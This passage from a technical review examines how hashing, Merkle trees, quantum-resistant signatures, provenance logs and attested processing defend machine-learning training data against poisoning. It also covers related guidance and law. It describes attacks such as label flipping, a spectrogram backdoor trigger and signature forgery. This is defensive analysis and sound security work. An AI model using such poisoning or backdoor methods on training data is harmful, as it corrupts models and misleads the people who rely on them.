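The tree adds little for a training program that loads every file, because a single hash of the complete manifest, including the file hashes, would reveal the same changes. The tree is more useful to an auditor who has only a few clips, or to a project that often corrects its labels.

The formula joins the fields without separators, so a record named "clip1" in class 12 and one named "clip11" in class 2 both begin "clip112". An attacker who could rename records might therefore change a label without changing the hash. Separators or fixed-length fields prevent this.

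### VAMP, Sentry and Dahme's pipeline

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 paper from Microsoft, describes VAMP, which extends an earlier system for authenticating news photographs and video. Each VAMP manifest describes a dataset, a piece of software or a trained model and contains hashes of it, and its creator signs the whole manifest. Including software matters because an attacker who can edit the training program can delete the signature check.

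VAMP can hash a dataset as a whole or in chunks. Hashing in chunks lets the training program check each batch as it reads it, though batches of different sizes need different sets of hashes. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys, also vouch for the signers' keys. The paper describes a working web service but does not measure how much it slows training.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) focus on how fast data can be checked. They argue that users should check data every time they use it, because an insider can alter files long after the download. These checks can be slow. In their example, an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash a model of about 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate, checking a terabyte of driving data would take about 50 minutes.

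Sentry does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model. It hashes each sample as it arrives and adds the hashes together, keeping only a fixed number of the sum's last digits. If three samples had the one-digit hashes 7, 5 and 9, the sum would be 21 and Sentry would keep the 1. The order of the samples does not affect the total, so the method works even though training programs shuffle their data. Sentry keeps a separate total for each source and compares the totals with the signed ones after the last batch.

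The table shows the share of the data pipeline's running time spent on authentication, with 32 samples per batch. Running time here does not include training.

| Dataset | Ordinary processor | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 41% | 13% |
| Hellaswag (text) | 76% | 5% |

Increasing the number of sources from 1 to 128 made authentication only 15% slower, so a project like the New York network could have each of its 55 microphones sign its own recordings. The stored hashes added 6.5% to the size of CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny. A 64-byte hash would add about 0.03% to a two-second, 16-bit recording at 48,000 samples a second.

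Sentry has two weaknesses as a defence against poisoning. It finishes its check only after the model has trained on all the data once, so the program must discard the model if the check fails. More seriously, Gan and Ghodsi describe the hash as covering a sample's raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and list the label separately. Unless something else protects the labels, a flipped label would pass the check.

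Dahme's pipeline protects the labels because each leaf includes them. It also checks the root before loading any data. But if the program then rereads the files on each of 20 passes, an intruder could replace them after the check. Sentry avoids this gap by hashing the same bytes that the GPU receives. A combined design could check the root first, then compare each sample and its label with the matching leaf as they load.

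In Dahme's design, every stage signs its output with ML-DSA-65, a signature method that NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. The paper reports no measurements of speed or storage. The signatures should add little overhead, since each stage needs only one, of about 3.3 kilobytes. Most of the processing would be reading and hashing the files.

### Forging old signatures

Sentry uses ECDSA, a common signature method that a large quantum computer could break by calculating the secret key from the public one. Dahme warns of a "harvest-now, forge-later" attack, in which an attacker archives signed manifests today and forges poisoned ones once such a computer exists.

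The name resembles that of a well-known threat to encryption, in which a spy records encrypted messages in transit to read them later. Unlike the spy, a forger doesn't have to intercept anything, because forgery requires only the public key, which the signer publishes. An archived manifest would mainly help the forger copy the format.

The danger remains for datasets that people use for many years. In 2040, a forger could produce a manifest dated 2026 that lists 48 trucks as cars, with a signature that passes every check. A developer retraining on the old recordings might believe it. The forgery could not affect a model that had finished training years earlier, but it could mislead anyone investigating what that model had learned.

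A dated public log prevents this even if the signature method fails. Suppose the project published its root in 2026 in an append-only log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them. The forged manifest has a different root, so it would match the entry only if the forger found altered data with the original hash. Dahme points out that SHA-256 would keep 128 bits of security against a quantum computer, which means finding such data would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far too many to carry out.

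The log works only if the people checking reject any release without an entry, since a forger could otherwise claim that the project never logged that release. It also needs copies that the project does not control. Dahme suggests the version-control system git as one possible log, but the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history, and commit dates come from the user's own computer. VAMP uses a shared ledger that preserves the order of entries, partly because an attacker can set a local clock to any date. Sentry builds on Sigstore, a software-signing system with its own public log.

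Quantum-resistant signatures remain worthwhile for long-lived sensors. A microphone installed in 2027 may still be signing recordings in 2040, and an old log entry cannot be used to verify a new recording.

### Signatures across preprocessing

Because preprocessing changes a file's hash, the training program needs some other evidence that a spectrogram came from the signed recording by honest processing.

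The simplest solution is for each stage to check the signature on its input, process the data and sign the output. VAMP supports this with transformation manifests, which point to the manifests of the input files. An auditor can follow these pointers from a trained model back to the original recordings. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend storing a resized or cropped file as a new entry that documents the change. They exempt temporary changes, which is sensible because many training programs alter each sample at random on every pass. Over 250 passes, the 5,286 patches in the Ilmenau training set would produce about 1.3 million versions.

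Re-signing shows who ran the processing but not whether the data was tampered with along the way. If the spectrogram code adds a bright square to 48 truck spectrograms, as in Dahme's backdoor experiment, the stage will sign them along with the rest. Sentry would also miss tampering during processing, because it hashes images before the program crops and rotates them.

Reproducible processing can expose the square. If the project publishes its code, settings and software versions, someone else can process the signed recordings again and compare the results. The checker does not need to redo every spectrogram. If 48 of 9,600 are false, redoing a random 600 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

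The hashes agree only if the results match exactly. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU that adds numbers in a different order can therefore produce a spectrogram that looks identical but has a different hash. Checkers can instead compare the numbers and allow tiny differences. The project must also record any random choices and any averages taken over the whole dataset, because nobody could reproduce a rescaled patch from Ilmenau without those averages.

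Attested hardware provides evidence of how data was processed without anyone having to rerun the processing. A processor runs the code in a secure enclave, an area that other programs on the machine cannot read or change, and signs a statement of which program ran. If the program also reports the hashes of its input and output, the statement can link a spectrogram to a recording. The NSA guidance recommends secure enclaves for data processing, and Gan and Ghodsi note that recent Nvidia GPUs offer similar isolation. The auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone still has to read the code, because an enclave will also run a script that adds a trigger.

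Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust the chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs that a language model's fine-tuning followed a declared program and used a dataset fixed in advance by a Merkle tree. Anyone can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds, but producing it took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step. Dahme's network made 20 passes through roughly 6,700 clips, or about 4,200 steps with batches of 32, so at the same speed the proofs would take 20 to 36 hours. A small sound classifier might need less time, but nobody appears to have tried this with sensor data.

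### Poison with a valid signature

The table shows how several attacks described earlier would fare if every stage from the sensor onwards signed its output and checked its input.

| Attack | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Someone edits labels after the annotator signs them | Fails |
| Someone replaces a dataset on a download server | Fails |
| Spectrogram code adds a bright square | Passes |
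| Billboards match the traffic lights | Passes |
| A transmitter sends bursts during data collection | Passes |
| A volunteer wears a metal plate and supplies a false label | Passes |
| Malicious firmware adds points to a LiDAR scan | Passes |
| An annotator signs a false label | Passes |

In the cases that pass, the false information enters before a signature or through someone authorised to sign.

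An attacker who steals a key can sign anything its owner could. Once the owner discovers the theft, they can tell others to reject the key, but that would also cast doubt on honest work from before the theft. With a dated log, the project can identify the earlier signatures, because the thief cannot backdate entries. It then has to recheck only what the key signed between the theft and its discovery. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it makes copying harder, although an intruder who controls the computer may still be able to use the chip to sign data.

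Similarly, signing an existing dataset such as the Melbourne recordings today proves only that it has not changed since it was signed. Gan and Ghodsi explicitly assume that providers are honest. The NSA guidance asks users to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before signing it on arrival, but that check depends on the imperfect detection methods that signing was supposed to improve on.

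### Testing Dahme's two claims

Signing labels would stop an outsider who edited a labelling firm's files afterwards. But Dahme's threat model includes a compromised labelling firm and a malicious insider, and either could falsify labels before signing them. This contradicts the study's conclusion that hashing, Merkle trees and quantum-resistant signatures are "the only reliable defenses" against both of its attacks.

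Dahme also recommends monitoring per-class scores as a second layer of defence, so the recommended design is more cautious than the conclusion.

A signature check reliably detects any change made to data after signing, even to a single label, whereas statistical detectors miss some poisoned data and flag some clean data. But the check cannot distinguish an attack from a harmless change, such as converting a file to another format.

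The other claim is that the design "applies without modification" to thermal, radio, radar and LiDAR data. This is true of the tree, because SHA-256 works on any file, but the leaf would have to change. It has room for one sound file, one spectrogram and one label, while a LiDAR scan may have dozens of labelled boxes, several camera images and a file that records how the sensors line up. If the leaf omits the alignment file, an attacker can move every box by editing that file, without changing the root. A thermal leaf would similarly need the gain-control settings or the raw measurements, since the same grey value can represent different temperatures.

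Federated training of radar classifiers needs a different structure. Each organisation keeps its images to itself, so the central server cannot compute a root from the files. Each organisation could sign its own root, but the server would need further proof that the organisation had trained on those images.

### Narrowing the suspects

Despite these limits, signatures reduce the number of people who can poison data unnoticed. If each device in the New York network signed its clips as it recorded them, neither the receiving server nor the storage administrators could alter a clip without the clip failing the signature check. That would leave people who can change the device's software, steal its key or make a noise beside its microphone.

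After an attack, a project can use the signatures to find every label that a dishonest annotator signed, check those labels against video and retrain without the false ones. If someone altered the records later, a program can locate the changes by comparing the old and new Merkle trees. It starts at the root and follows only the branches whose hashes differ, so finding one altered clip among 9,600 requires comparing about 28 hashes. Signed records could also supply the reliable information about origins that the provenance test needs.

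This works best if every person and device has a separate key, because a signature from a team's shared key identifies only the team. Deleting the suspect annotator's work can also do harm. If they had labelled a third of the 182 trucks in the Melbourne training set, deletion would remove about 60 examples of a rare class. Relabelling the clips would take longer but keep them.

### Official guidance and law

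The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners comes closest to recommending this scheme. It advises organisations to use quantum-resistant signatures, keep an append-only ledger of changes, and check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. The guidance also recommends searching for anomalies and asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known poison, so it does not rely on signing alone.

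Its advice that slow changes in a model's performance suggest natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack, could mislead because a label flip against a rare class may barely change overall accuracy.

Unlike the voluntary guidance, the EU's AI Act is law. Its *Article 15*, reproduced on a European Commission page, covers accuracy and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data, explicitly including data poisoning. The article does not mention hashes or signatures, and it allows the choice of measures to depend on the circumstances and the risks.

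These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

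Article 15 will not apply directly to cars even then. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* page shows that only a few other articles cover products in Section B of Annex I, which includes vehicles. The European Union also moved machinery to that section in the 2026 regulation.

Cars instead have their own cybersecurity rules. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires manufacturers to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment and manage risks from suppliers, which could include labelling firms. Manufacturers' security processes must cover the whole period before a vehicle's approval, when its first models would normally be trained. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a false label on a labelling firm's server does not clearly fit that definition.

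Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack methods in the regulation's list of threats. They fall under seven headings, including back-end servers, update procedures, and data and code, but training data has no heading of its own. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records the adoption of a supplement with better explanations and examples of spoofing.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules take effect in January 2027 and require rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). An auditor could reasonably ask under such rules how a manufacturer protects its training data, but the recording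 requirement does not by itself oblige anyone to sign that data.
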